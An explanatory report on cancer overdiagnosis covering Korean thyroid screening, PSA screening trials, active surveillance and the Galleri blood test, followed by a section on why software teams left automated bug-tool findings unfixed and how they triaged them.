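Other evidence suggests that scans produced this pattern, rather than a real epidemic held in check by better treatment. *Thyroid Cancer Screening in South Korea Increases Detection of Papillary Cancers* (2016) compared the country's 16 regions. Those with more screening had many more diagnoses (a correlation of 0.77), but only of papillary cancer, the common slow-growing type. Kang and colleagues found that richer Koreans had more thyroid cancer, while poorer Koreans were more likely to die of it. For lung cancer and stroke, which doctors rarely overdiagnose, poorer people had both more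 disease and more deaths. Rich people buy more scans, which would explain the thyroid results, and it is hard to think of a cause of the cancer itself that would make it more common but less deadly among the rich. In a study summarised by ecancer, the International Agency for Research on Cancer estimated that about 90% of thyroid cancer cases in Korean women from 2003 to 2007 were overdiagnosed.

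Many of the new tumours did not look harmless. More than 60% of the increase consisted of cancers that had grown beyond the thyroid or reached nearby lymph nodes. Such spread is a bad sign in most organs, but Park and colleagues argue that it is normal for papillary cancer. Even among tumours smaller than 10 millimetres, more than a fifth had reached the lymph nodes, and patients with this stage of disease lived as long as other Koreans of their age. A surgeon who found cancer in a patient's lymph nodes would still have had trouble advising her to leave it untreated.

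Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, studied 434,228 patients. About 93% had surgery, and surgeons removed the whole thyroid in two-thirds of all patients. People without a thyroid have to take hormone tablets for life, and 92% of all patients had prescriptions for the tablets lasting more than three months. Doctors also gave 44% of patients radioactive iodine, which destroys any remaining thyroid tissue.

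The operation can also damage the nerves to the vocal cords or the small glands behind the thyroid that control calcium in the blood. Kang and colleagues counted patients who needed care for one of these problems more than a month after surgery. In 2012 there were 6,937 of them, about one for every six new diagnoses. That year, 358 people died of thyroid cancer.

### The doctors' campaign and what followed

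In March 2014, eight Korean doctors publicly urged healthy people to stop having thyroid scans, and the press reported on their appeal. That November, foreign outlets, including MinnPost (2014), covered a medical journal's account of the Korean figures. Within a year of the campaign's launch, surgeons were doing 35% fewer thyroid cancer operations.

The campaign may not have caused the whole decline. Oh, Lim and colleagues (2021), in *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea*, found that diagnoses peaked in 2012, two years before the campaign began. They suggest that new guidelines, which discouraged doctors from sampling very small lumps, had already started the decline. Kang and colleagues' yearly counts show that new cases fell by 3% in 2013, then by 25% in 2014 and 21% in 2015. So the guidelines may have ended the rise, but most of the fall came after the doctors spoke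 out.

Ten years later, a study seemed to show that the campaign had led to more deaths. Kim and colleagues grouped patients by year of diagnosis and calculated thyroid cancer deaths per 1,000 patients per year of follow-up. The rate was 0.76 for patients diagnosed in 2013 and 2.70 for those diagnosed in 2018. The Asia Business Daily's *There Is No "Good Cancer"... Mortality Rate Rises for This Cancer* mistakenly reported these as deaths per 1,000 people. In a country of about 52 million, 2.70 per 1,000 people would mean about 140,000 deaths a year, but thyroid cancer kills only a few hundred.

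The correct figure is less alarming than it looks, because the number of patients had changed. Suppose 300 people a year die of a cancer. If doctors diagnose 40,000 people a year, that is 7.5 deaths per 1,000 patients. If doctors stop looking for harmless tumours and diagnose only 20,000, the rate rises to 15 per 1,000, although the number of deaths hasn't changed. The opposite effect made screening in Japan look misleadingly good, because finding more harmless tumours lowered the number of deaths per patient.

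Diagnoses fell by a little under half, which could roughly double the death rate among patients, but Kim and colleagues found that it had more than tripled. Short follow-up probably explains part of the difference. The data ended in December 2019, so the researchers could observe the 2018 patients for two years at most. The most aggressive thyroid cancers kill within months, so a short study includes those deaths but misses the many later years with few deaths, which would lower the average. The rise was also confined to patients who had the whole thyroid removed or had no surgery. After 2013, surgeons increasingly removed only part of the gland from low-risk patients, which left the more dangerous cases in the other two groups.

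Deaths per head of population are the better test, and they fell. *Long-Term Changes in the Mortality Rates of Thyroid Cancer in Korea*, by Choi, Kim and colleagues, reports that the age-adjusted death rate peaked at 0.77 per 100,000 in 2002 and fell to 0.36 in 2020. If doctors had begun to miss dangerous tumours, more patients should have arrived with cancer that had spread to distant organs, but Oh and colleagues found that such cases declined from 2010 to 2016. The Korean data therefore don't undermine the overdiagnosis account, but they can't yet rule out later harm, because thyroid cancer sometimes kills people ten or twenty years after diagnosis.

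A different objection is that the scans may have been saving lives, given the long decline in deaths. Choi and colleagues think that earlier discovery of some advanced cancers may have contributed to the decline, along with better treatment. The regional comparison found no link between screening and mortality, but its margin of error was so wide that it could have missed one. According to *Beyond Overdiagnosis* (2026), randomised trials have never confirmed that thyroid screening works.

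If screening caused the whole drop in the death rate from 0.77 to 0.36, it prevented roughly 200 deaths a year in a population of 50 million, which sets an approximate upper limit on the benefit. That would be a substantial benefit, but it involved tens of thousands of operations a year and left several thousand people with damaged voices or calcium problems. The true benefit is probably much smaller, since deaths began to fall in the early 2000s, before most of the scanning, and kept falling after the scanning declined.

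### Prostate cancer, where screening saves some lives

The usual screening test for prostate cancer measures the blood level of PSA, a protein made by the prostate. Cancer raises the level, but so does harmless enlargement of the prostate. A European trial randomly assigned 162,236 men aged 55 to 69 in eight countries to either repeated invitations for PSA tests or no invitation. Most centres tested men every four years.

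*European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening* reported in 2025 that, after a median of 23 years, men invited to screening were 13% less likely to have died of prostate cancer than men in the control group. About 14 in every 1,000 invited men died of it, compared with 16 in every 1,000 in the control group. Screening prevented one death from prostate cancer for every 456 men invited, or one for every 12 men diagnosed.

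The 12 diagnoses in the second number must be additional ones, which would not have happened without screening. *Prostate Cancer Screening in Contemporary Era* (2026) notes that doctors had diagnosed 8.2% of the invited men by the trial's first report, against 4.8% of the others. At that rate, 456 invited men would include about 37 with a diagnosis, not 12. The man whose life screening saves is probably not among the 12, because a cancer serious enough to kill him would have been diagnosed anyway. To save him, doctors gave a cancer diagnosis to about 12 other men who would otherwise have gone 23 years without one. A few of them might have developed symptoms even later, but they were at least 55 when the trial began, so most were probably overdiagnosed.

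The balance has improved as the trial has gone on.

| Median follow-up | Men invited per death prevented | Additional diagnoses per death prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 9 years | 1,410 | 48 |
| 16 years | 628 | 18 |
| 23 years | 456 | 12 |

The harms of screening come earlier than its benefits. A man may have an operation at 60 that leaves him impotent or incontinent but prevents a death that would have come at 78. A trial that stops after nine years counts nearly all of the operations but few of the prevented deaths. Longer follow-up therefore makes screening look better, and ecancer's *Long-term European study confirms PSA screening saves lives* (2025) describes the benefits as growing over time. The men who were harmed have also lived with the side effects for longer, which the table does not show.

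False positives add to the harm. The ASCO Post's *Extended ERSPC Analysis Demonstrates Long-Term Mortality Benefit of PSA Screening* reports that 28% of the men who took the test had at least one positive result, and only 24% of the resulting biopsies found cancer. The men whose biopsies found nothing had undergone the procedure because of a positive result that was probably wrong.

Other trials have been less encouraging. In an American trial, so many men in the comparison group had PSA tests on their own initiative that researchers were comparing more testing with slightly less. A British trial invited men for a single test and found a small benefit after 15 years. *The Benefits and Harms of Screening for Prostate Cancer in Adults* (2026) pooled both with the European trial and estimated that screening prevented about one death per 1,000 men invited, roughly half the European figure. The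 reviewers found no eligible studies that measured impotence, incontinence or psychological effects, so they could estimate the benefit of screening much more reliably than its main harms.

Governments have read this evidence cautiously. In Britain, men over 50 can ask their family doctor for a PSA test, but the health service does not invite them to have one. In a draft recommendation of November 2025, the UK National Screening Committee proposed keeping this policy because it judged that inviting all men would probably do more harm than good. It supported regular screening only for men with harmful variants of the BRCA genes, who are at higher risk. Some specialists read the trial more favourably, including the urologist Veeru Kasivisvanathan, who told the Science Media Centre that the 23-year figures showed an improved balance between risk and benefit.

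In 2012 the US Preventive Services Task Force gave PSA screening a grade of D, advising against it for all men. In 2018 it changed the grade to C for men aged 55 to 69, leaving the choice to each man and his doctor, but kept the D for men aged 70 and over. It had not replaced that advice when its meetings stopped. The two countries are closer than their official positions suggest, since a man in his sixties can have the test in either if he wants it. Leaving the choice to him seems right, because the test has a small chance of saving his life and a larger chance of making him a patient needlessly, and men differ in how they weigh impotence at 60 against death at 78.

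### Why the word "cancer" led to treatment

A pathologist calls a tumour cancer because of how its cells look under a microscope and whether they are invading the tissue around them. This diagnosis describes the tumour at the time of the biopsy, but patients and doctors took it as a prediction of how the tumour would behave. For most of the twentieth century that did little harm, because people usually went to a doctor only when a tumour was already causing trouble, and such tumours generally did get worse. Screening found tumours that looked the same but were much less likely to get worse, and doctors continued to treat them the same way.

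The name of a condition can change which treatment people choose. Omer and colleagues (2013) asked 394 healthy women to imagine being diagnosed with abnormal cells confined to a milk duct, a condition that may or may not become invasive breast cancer. Each woman read three descriptions that gave the condition different names but listed the same treatments and outcomes. When it was called "noninvasive cancer", 47% chose surgery, compared with 34% for "breast lesion" and 31% for "abnormal cells". These choices were hypothetical, and real patients also have a doctor's advice to consider, but doctors have their own reasons to operate. Everyone can see the mistake if a tumour they leave alone kills the patient, but nobody finds out if they remove a harmless one.

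Treating fewer of the cancers that screening found would have helped more with prostate cancer than with neuroblastoma. Leaving the harmless neuroblastomas alone would have spared the babies surgery, but the programme would still have been pointless because it missed the tumours that killed. Prostate screening does catch some dangerous cancers. If doctors could monitor the low-risk ones and operate only on those that progressed, they could keep most of the benefit and avoid much of the harm.

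## How did doctors learn to leave some detected cancers alone?

Some doctors began monitoring cancers that most surgeons would have removed, and counted how many got worse. In 1993 a hospital in Kobe, Japan, started offering monitoring to people with very small thyroid tumours. Few of the tumours grew, and the hospital has reported no deaths from them. The strongest evidence is on prostate cancer, where a British trial randomly assigned men to monitoring or treatment and followed them for 15 years. For early breast lesions, the main trial has reported only two-year results, and two years is too short to tell whether monitoring is safe.

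### How active surveillance works

*Active surveillance* means monitoring a detected condition and treating it only if it progresses. Doctors choose patients whose cancer looks unlikely to spread soon, repeat the same measurements on a schedule, and reconsider treatment if a result crosses a threshold. The table shows the rules at Kuma Hospital in Kobe, in the British ProtecT trial, and in COMET, an American trial for women with abnormal cells confined to a milk duct (ductal carcinoma in situ, or DCIS).

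| | Kuma Hospital (thyroid) | ProtecT (prostate) | COMET (DCIS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Adults with a tumour of about 10 mm or less and no sign of spread | Men with cancer confined to the prostate | Women with low- or intermediate-grade DCIS and no invasive cancer in the biopsy |
| Check-ups | Ultrasound and blood tests once or twice a year | PSA test every 3 months for a year, then every 6 to 12 months | Mammogram every 6 months |
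| Warning sign | Growth of 3 mm, or cancer in a lymph node | PSA up by 50% within a year, or any other concern | A suspicious change, followed by a biopsy that finds invasive cancer |

A tumour's location can also rule out leaving it alone. According to *The Landmark Series*, a review of thyroid surgery, Kuma's doctors originally excluded tumours close to the windpipe or to the nerve that controls the vocal cords, where even slight growth could do serious damage.

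Ultrasound measurements of the same tumour fluctuate, so Kuma's doctors average the first two scans and count a tumour as growing only if two later scans in a row show an increase of at least 3 mm. A lower threshold would send more people to surgery because of measurement error, while a higher one would give a dangerous tumour longer to spread.

Patients under surveillance have years of appointments. Men with prostate cancer now usually have repeat biopsies as well, which can cause bleeding and infection. Doctors also can't remove the risk that a cancer will progress unnoticed. *Strategies adopted by men to deal with uncertainty and anxiety* reports that ProtecT's staff warned men this might happen until it was too late for a cure. Even so, monitoring did not make men more anxious or depressed than treatment did over the first six years, according to *Modelling the lifetime cost-effectiveness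 of radical prostatectomy, radiotherapy and active monitoring*. Treated patients also worry, because their cancer can come back.

### Small thyroid cancers at Kuma Hospital

Doctors already had reason to think most small thyroid cancers were harmless. Harach and colleagues (1985) had found them in about a third of 101 autopsies in Finland, but very few people die of thyroid cancer. Akira Miyauchi, a surgeon at Kuma, proposed that monitoring would reveal the few tumours that were progressing, that surgery would still work for those patients, and that operating on everyone would do more harm than good.

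Miyauchi, Ito and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Outcomes of Active Surveillance and Immediate Surgery for Adult Patients*, report on 5,646 people diagnosed with thyroid cancer between 1993 and 2019. Of these, 3,222 chose surveillance and 2,424 had surgery within a year. Among those on surveillance, the chance of the tumour growing was 4.7% within 10 years and 6.6% within 20. The chance of cancer appearing in a lymph node was 1.0% within 10 years and 1.6% within 20. One patient in each group developed cancer in distant organs, and nobody in either group died of thyroid cancer.

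Surgery slightly reduced spread to the lymph nodes. After ten years, the cancer had spread there in 0.4% of the surgery group and 1.1% of the surveillance group, a difference of 7 people in every 1,000. But immediate surgery permanently paralysed a vocal cord in about 9 of every 1,000 patients, even though Kuma's surgeons specialise in thyroid operations. It also cost about four times as much as surveillance over ten years.

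Of the patients on surveillance, 394 (12%) eventually had an operation, but only 94 of them had it because the disease had progressed. In 163 cases the doctor preferred to operate, and in 58 the patient did. Among the first 162 people who chose surveillance, before 2002, about a third later had surgery. Doctors and patients both seem to have become more confident in surveillance with experience.

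Patients were not randomly assigned, and those who had immediate surgery tended to be younger and have larger tumours, so the comparison between the groups is weak. The absence of deaths among the 3,222 monitored people is impressive even without a comparison. But half had been followed for less than about seven years, and the hospital had lost touch with a quarter, so a few deaths may still occur.

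### The ProtecT trial of prostate cancer

ProtecT's researchers offered PSA tests to British men and randomly assigned 1,643 of those with prostate cancer to monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. *Fifteen-Year Outcomes after Monitoring, Surgery, or Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* (Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues, 2023) reported the results after a median follow-up of 15 years.

| | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
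|---|---|---|---|
| Men assigned | 545 | 553 | 545 |
| Died of prostate cancer | 17 (3.1%) | 12 (2.2%) | 16 (2.9%) |
| Cancer spread to other parts of the body | 51 (9.4%) | 26 (4.7%) | 27 (5.0%) |
| Any clinical progression | 25.9% | 10.5% | 11.0% |

About 97% of the men in each group survived their prostate cancer, and the small differences in deaths could easily be due to chance. But only 45 men died of it, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit from treatment. Monitoring clearly allowed the cancer to spread in more men than treatment did, about 5 more per 100. Freddie Hamdy, who led the trial, told Medical Xpress (2023) that he had seen this difference at ten years and expected it to lead to more deaths by 15, "but it did not". It still might, and men whose cancer has spread often need hormone treatment, which has unpleasant side effects.

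Treatment had lasting side effects. Donovan and colleagues (2023) found that 24% of the surgery group were using pads for leaking urine after 12 years, compared with 11% of the monitoring group and 8% of the radiotherapy group. At seven years, 18% of men in the surgery group could have erections firm enough for sex, compared with 30% on monitoring. Radiotherapy caused more bowel problems. The difference between treated and untreated men is larger than the difference between these groups, because more than half of the monitoring group eventually had surgery or radiotherapy. About a quarter of the monitoring group were alive at the end of the study without having had any treatment.

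Men who choose surveillance today may do better than the men in ProtecT. *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance*, a review of low-risk prostate cancer, points out that more than a third of the trial's participants had cancers that doctors would now class as intermediate or high risk. The trial also relied mainly on PSA, without the MRI scans that doctors now use to check for dangerous tumours. Medical Xpress reported that about 60% of men with low-risk cancer in the United States were choosing surveillance by 2023.

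### COMET and the uncertainty over DCIS

Surgeons remove DCIS because some of it becomes *invasive*, meaning that the cells break out of the duct into the surrounding breast. The COMET trial randomly assigned 957 women to either standard care (surgery with or without radiotherapy) or monitoring. Women in both groups could take hormone-blocking drugs. *The Canadian Breast Cancer Symposium 2025* reports that after two years, 4.2% of the monitoring group and 5.9% of the standard care group had been diagnosed with invasive cancer in the same breast. Monitoring therefore met the trial's test for being no worse than surgery.

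Surgery led to more diagnoses of invasive cancer, probably because a needle biopsy samples only part of the abnormal area and surgeons find invasive cancers that it missed. A review, *Ductal carcinoma in situ*, gives estimates of up to 26% for how often this happens. In monitored women, the same cancers would stay hidden until they grew, so the two-year figures partly reflect how thoroughly doctors had looked. Many women also declined the care they were assigned, which would make the two groups' results look more alike. Hwang and colleagues (2024), who ran the trial, reported that only 264 of the 473 women in the standard-care group had surgery.

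Two years of follow-up is also too short. Thorat (2025) notes in *COMETgazing* that the median time to invasive cancer was 4.9 years among women in an earlier trial who had no further treatment after surgery for DCIS. But Thorat sees a hint of overdiagnosis in the results. If monitoring continues to find fewer invasive cancers than surgery does, some of the cancers found by surgery may be harmless.

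Results were less encouraging in LORETTA, a Japanese trial in which women with low-risk DCIS took tamoxifen, a hormone-blocking drug, instead of having surgery. *Imaging Ductal Carcinoma In Situ in the Era of De-Escalation* reports an estimated 9.8% risk of invasive cancer in the same breast within five years, above the trial's limit of 7%. The margin of error ran from 5.2% to 16.1%, so the true risk could be below that limit. A Dutch trial, LORD, will compare the outcomes of monitoring and surgery after ten years. In August 2026, *Leveraging endocrine sensitivity in ER-positive DCIS* reported that long-term results from the monitoring trials were not yet available.

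### What made it safe to wait

Surveillance is safe if doctors know how often a disease progresses, can see a warning sign when it does, and have a treatment that still works when started later. Small thyroid cancers meet all three requirements. They rarely progress, ultrasound shows when they do, and surgery after several years of monitoring usually works as well as immediate surgery.

Prostate cancer meets the conditions for safe monitoring less well. PSA was a poor warning sign, and doctors in the ProtecT trial caught some cancers only after they had spread. Most men were protected because the disease moves slowly and treatment can hold it back for years. With DCIS, nobody yet knows the ten-year risk without surgery, and a mammogram can miss the change to invasive cancer. The case for monitoring DCIS therefore has much less support, although it may turn out to be right.

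Doctors can learn how often a condition progresses only by leaving some people untreated. Wilson and Jungner had warned that this becomes unthinkable once everyone is routinely treated. Doctors at Kuma Hospital overcame this problem by letting patients choose between surgery and observation, and promising surgery at the first sign that the cancer was progressing.

### Finding fewer harmless cancers

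Doctors can also reduce overtreatment by not diagnosing harmless tumours. *Treatment hotspots and controversies in papillary thyroid microcarcinoma* explains that guidelines now advise against routine biopsy of thyroid lumps under 10 mm unless they have worrying features, and describes this as the most effective way to prevent needless treatment.

For prostate cancer, MRI helps because it shows dangerous tumours better than harmless ones. Doctors used to take about a dozen needle samples from fixed positions in the prostate, which could miss a large tumour and hit a trivial one. In the PRECISION trial, Kasivisvanathan and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 500 men with suspected cancer to have either this standard biopsy or an MRI scan first. Men with a clear scan, 28% of the MRI group, had no biopsy. Doctors found dangerous cancers in 38% of the MRI group, compared with 26% of the standard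 biopsy group, and low-risk cancers in 9%, compared with 22%.

A Swedish screening trial suggests that this approach also works among men without symptoms, though it may miss some dangerous cancers. Hugosson and colleagues (2022) found that taking samples only from areas that looked suspicious on MRI halved the detection of low-risk cancers, from 1.2% of men to 0.6%. This method also detected slightly fewer dangerous cancers (0.9% against 1.1%), but that difference could be due to chance.

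Pathologists *grade* a tumour sample to help predict what the tumour will do. The usual scale for prostate cancer, the Gleason score, adds together grades for the two most common patterns of cells. The lowest score in current use is 6. Ross and colleagues (2012) looked for spread to the lymph nodes among more than 14,000 men whose cancers had been graded 6 or below after their prostates were removed. They found 22 apparent cases, re-examined the 19 for which tissue was available, and found higher-grade cancer in all 19. Purely Gleason 6 tumours seem almost never to spread.

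### Should doctors stop calling these tumours cancer?

The experiment by Omer and colleagues suggested that the word "cancer" makes people more likely to choose surgery. Eggener and colleagues (2022) proposed dropping the word for Gleason 6 prostate tumours.

Pathologists have already renamed one thyroid tumour. Nikiforov and colleagues (2016) studied 109 people with a tumour that looked like papillary cancer under the microscope but stayed inside its capsule. After 10 to 26 years, all were alive with no sign of disease. The group replaced "carcinoma" with "noninvasive follicular thyroid neoplasm with papillary-like nuclear features", or NIFTP. Patients still need the first operation, because a pathologist has to examine the whole capsule, but they avoid further treatment, such as radioactive iodine, and years of believing they have had cancer.

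Opponents of renaming Gleason 6 tumours argue that a biopsy may have missed something worse. Epstein and colleagues (2012) found that tumours were graded higher after surgery than at biopsy in about 36% of men whose biopsies scored 6 or below. Those men had chosen surgery, and most biopsies at the time did not use MRI, so the share is probably lower among men on surveillance now. Still, a man who is told he doesn't have cancer may skip the check-ups that would find a dangerous tumour, and his insurer may stop paying for them. Some pathologists also object that Gleason 6 cells invade surrounding tissue, which is part of what "cancer" means. Many men also already choose surveillance under the old name.

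Renaming is easier to justify for NIFTP, where the pathologist has seen the whole tumour, than for a prostate tumour that doctors know only from needle samples. For the prostate tumour, it seems better to keep the name for now and explain that the risk is low.

### A blood test for many cancers at once

Health officials now have to decide whether to screen for dozens of cancers with one blood test. The best-studied test of this kind is Galleri, made by the American company GRAIL. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood, which carry chemical tags called methyl groups. The pattern of tags differs between cancerous and healthy cells, and between organs. Galleri looks for patterns typical of cancer and, if it finds one, predicts one or two places where the tumour may be.

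GRAIL funded NHS-Galleri, a trial with England's National Health Service. Researchers took blood from 142,250 people aged 50 to 77 once a year for up to three years. They tested the samples from a randomly chosen half of the participants and stored the rest.

The test did fairly well as a detector. *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,801 of about 197,000 tests were positive, and 52% of those led to a cancer diagnosis within a year. That positive predictive value is high for screening, and it reflects a false positive rate of only 0.45%. The test also correctly predicted the location of 92% of the cancers it found. But it caught only 31% of the cancers that doctors diagnosed within a year of a blood sample. It found 89% of liver and bile duct cancers but fewer than 3% of melanomas, so a negative result offers little reassurance.

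Doctors also can't simply dismiss a positive result when they find no cancer. Of the 303 people in the first round whose positive result did not lead to a diagnosis within a year, 54 were diagnosed with cancer over the next two rounds, usually in a place the test had predicted.

The trial's main purpose was to see whether testing would reduce late-stage cancer. Doctors grade a cancer's spread from stage I, a small local tumour, to stage IV, cancer in distant organs. The researchers counted stage III and IV diagnoses of 12 cancers that together cause over 60% of cancer deaths. They had expected testing to cut these diagnoses by about 20%, but *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reported no reduction.

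| Diagnoses of the 12 cancers | Tested | Not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Stage I or II | 647 | 559 |
| Stage III | 360 | 287 |
| Stage IV | 341 | 394 |

The tested group had 53 fewer stage IV cancers but 73 more at stage III. Even if those 53 cancers had all been found at stage III instead, the group would still have had 20 extra stage III cases and 88 extra early ones. Some of those people would have been diagnosed later anyway, and others may have been overdiagnosed. Sasieni and colleagues think overdiagnosis is unlikely, because people with positive results in earlier studies had about average survival for cancer patients, and harmless tumours would have raised it. But they accept that the question needs longer follow-up.

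### Can an earlier stage stand in for fewer deaths?

Screening trials that count deaths take a decade or more, so GRAIL and the trial's researchers chose to count late-stage cancers, which gives results sooner. This is a better measure than survival or the share of cancers found early, because finding harmless tumours can't lower the count of late-stage cancers.

A cancer found at an earlier stage may still kill the patient just as soon. This seems to have happened in a British trial of ovarian cancer screening with about 200,000 women. Menon and colleagues (2021) reported that one screening method reduced stage IV diagnoses by about a quarter and raised stage I diagnoses by nearly half, but did not reduce deaths from the disease.

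Feng and colleagues (2024) compared late-stage diagnoses with deaths across 41 screening trials. The two were closely correlated in trials of lung screening (0.92) but only weakly in trials of bowel cancer screening (0.39). In The Cancer Letter's *Pooled analysis questions reliability of an endpoint used in multi-cancer detection trials*, one of the researchers doubted that anyone could predict deaths from a total that mixes many cancers, some never screened for before. GRAIL correctly replied that the analysis concerned tests for single cancers, but that leaves the company without direct evidence that its own measure works. *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points* describes a model in which testing cut late-stage cancer by 6% to 23%, depending on the assumptions, while five-year cancer deaths fell by 6% to 9%. If the model is right, the size of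 the drop in late-stage cancer would be a poor guide to the number of lives saved.

Since the trial missed its target, the test's supporters have emphasised the 14% fall in stage IV cancer. The fall grew from 9% in the first round to 26% in the third, as we would expect if regular testing works. But the researchers had not planned to rely on this result alone, and the ovarian trial shows that such a fall need not save lives. The tested group also had 21% fewer cancers diagnosed in an emergency, which is promising but need not save lives either.

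An editorial published with the results gave "an unambiguous 'no'" to the question of whether the test was ready for population-wide screening (quoted in Levin-Scherz, *Grail multicancer early detection test*, 2026). Advisers to the FDA, who voted the same week, were more favourable. They voted 10 to 0 that the test is safe, 6 to 4 that it is effective, and 7 to 2, with one abstention, that its benefits outweigh its risks, according to GRAIL's *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2026). The FDA has yet to decide, though Vohnoutka notes in *FDA Panel Narrowly Backs Multi-Cancer Blood Test Despite Doubts It Works* that the test is already on sale in the United States without approval. The panel and the editorial do not necessarily disagree, since allowing a test is different from offering it to everyone.

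Mass testing could also delay care for other patients. A study summarised by epocrates linked the trial to modest delays in cancer diagnosis in participating regions of England, probably because people with positive results needed the same scans and specialists.

England is now trying blood tests on people who are more likely to have cancer. EconoTimes' *England Begins Five-Year Trial of Blood Tests to Guide Cancer Referrals* (2026) describes a study that may involve more than 20,000 patients aged 45 or older who have seen their doctor about abdominal symptoms. Among healthy people, the NHS-Galleri researchers will compare cancer deaths three and six years after the final blood samples, in about 2027 and 2030. The results may still be unclear, because they recruited too few people to detect a modest difference in deaths.

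## Why did software teams leave so many reported bugs unfixed?

Software teams left bugs unfixed because automated tools found them faster than people could check and repair them. Most of the bugs would never have hurt anyone, so ignoring them was often as sensible as leaving a tiny thyroid tumour untreated. But a few were dangerous, and for years teams had no good way of telling which. Companies eventually got more bugs fixed by changing when and how programmers were told about them. Security teams could not fix every flaw, so they learned to rank flaws by how likely attackers were to use them.

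### How tools find bugs so cheaply

A *static analyser* is a program that examines another program's code without running it. For example, it can follow the paths through the code and report any that lock a piece of data, so that nothing else can change it, but never release the lock. Zoncolan, one of Facebook's analysers, checks more than 100 million lines of code in under 30 minutes. But an analyser often can't determine whether the program would ever take a reported path, so a programmer has to read the code and decide.

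A *fuzzer* runs a program on huge numbers of random or slightly damaged inputs to find ones that crash it. In 1990 Barton Miller and colleagues reported that random characters could crash between a quarter and a third of the standard utilities on the Unix systems they tested. Fuzzers raise fewer false alarms than static analysers, because a crash is real and the fuzzer saves the input that caused it. But hundreds of crashes can have the same cause, and somebody has to find that cause and work out whether an attacker could exploit it.

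A *vulnerability scanner* compares the software on an organisation's computers with the CVE catalogue of publicly known flaws. It reports each affected computer separately, so one flaw on 5,000 laptops produces 5,000 findings. A patch usually exists already, but staff have to check that it won't break anything before they install it.

Each of these tools produces a finding using little computer time, but dealing with it can take hours of skilled work. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) describes engineers who easily had hundreds of tasks waiting and might spend hours on an alert that turned out to be noise.

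### Coverity's customers and the bugs they dismissed

Coverity began selling a static analyser in 2002, and its developers expected customers to fix the bugs it found. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2010), their account of the work, describes how programmers who didn't understand a bug report usually labelled it a false positive. One wrongly insisted that C lets a program write just past the end of an array. Coverity stopped looking for some kinds of bug because explaining them was harder than finding them.

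False positives also led teams to leave real bugs unfixed. When more than about 30% of a tool's reports were false, people began to ignore the tool. They also dismissed complicated true bugs as false, which lowered their trust further. Coverity aimed to keep false positives under 20% in its established checks, and usually chose to miss some bugs rather than raise more false alarms.

Other customers accepted that a bug was real but were unconcerned. They said the program would crash and someone would call. As a rough rule, companies with fewer than 1,000 bugs fixed them, while those with more recorded the existing bugs and fixed only new ones. Leaving the old bugs alone had some justification, because much of the code in a large program has not changed for years and a repair can break something that works.

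Some customers did not want a better detector. One company had fixed about 1,200 of its 2,400 reported errors when it upgraded the tool, and the count jumped to 3,600. The manager was furious because the upgrade seemed to have undone his team's work. Some companies responded by never upgrading.

These recollections come from a vendor, Coverity, which had an interest in blaming its customers' lack of understanding rather than its product. Facebook and Google later published figures on the same problem in their own code.

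### Facebook's overnight lists

At first, Facebook ran its analyser Infer every night on all of its Android code. The Infer team reviewed the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the programmers who seemed best placed to fix them. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) reports that the programmers fixed almost none, although the team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false.

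The team then had Infer comment on each change while colleagues were reviewing it, before it became part of the main code. Programmers now fixed more than 70% of the reported issues, even though the analysis and its false positive rate were the same. This did not surprise Facebook's programmers, because overnight reports had interrupted them in the middle of other work and often concerned code they no longer worked on, while review comments arrived when they were already thinking about the code.

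Timing may not explain the whole improvement, because the bugs were different too. The overnight runs covered old code, while the review comments normally covered only problems the new change had introduced. Developers have less reason to stop work for an old bug that has never caused trouble than for a new one that might.

### How Google counted false positives

Google had similar failures with FindBugs, an analyser for Java code. From 2006 it ran every night and posted its findings on a web page that few programmers visited. In May 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week going through the warnings. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) reports that they reviewed 3,954 of 9,473 warnings, filed bug reports for 1,746 and fixed only 640. Many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix.

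Google's later surveys suggest why. Programmers considered 74% of the problems they saw when first building their code real, compared with 21% of those found in code already in the main codebase. By that stage, testing and review had caught most of the bugs that mattered.

The team behind Tricorder, the system that shows warnings during code review at Google, lets programmers judge its success. The team counts a warning as an *effective false positive* if the programmer takes no useful action after seeing it, even when the bug is real. Programmers can click "Not useful" on any warning, and if these clicks exceed 10% for an analyser, the team switches it off until its author has improved it.

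This rule gives a check's author a reason to explain bugs better. One check warned programmers when they misused a text-formatting function. About once a week, a programmer complained that the warning was wrong, though it was right every time. The complaints stopped after the team rewrote the warning to state what the function accepts.

Counting ignored warnings as false is sensible for ordinary bugs, because a warning helps only if someone acts on it. It is riskier for security flaws, which can be serious and hard to understand. Facebook tolerates more false alarms in its security warnings and sends many of those warnings to specialists instead of ordinary programmers. The specialists acted on more than 80% of Zoncolan's reports.

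Google went furthest with simple mistakes that a computer can correct, though many serious bugs cannot be fixed automatically. Its engineers generated a fix for every existing case and sent the fixes to the responsible teams for approval. They then set up the compiler, the program that turns source code into runnable software, to reject any new case. Programmers therefore learned of a mistake and received its fix at the same time. Of those surveyed, 57% were happy to get such a fix and only 2% objected.

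### The arithmetic of a backlog

Suppose a team receives 100 findings a month and can fix 10. Its backlog grows by 90 a month, to 1,080 after a year and 5,400 after five. If the team doubles and fixes 20, the backlog still grows by 80 a month. The backlog will keep growing as long as findings arrive faster than the team can fix them, and what the team achieves depends on which findings it fixes first.

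Suppose 5 of each month's 100 findings are dangerous. A team that picks 10 at random to fix will fix, on average, 0.5 dangerous flaws a month (10 × 5/100).

| How the team chooses | Findings fixed each month | Dangerous flaws fixed each month |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 10 | 0.5 |
| At random, with twice the staff | 20 | 1 |
| By a ranking with three of the five in the top ten | 10 | 3 |
| By a ranking with all five in the top ten | 10 | 5 |

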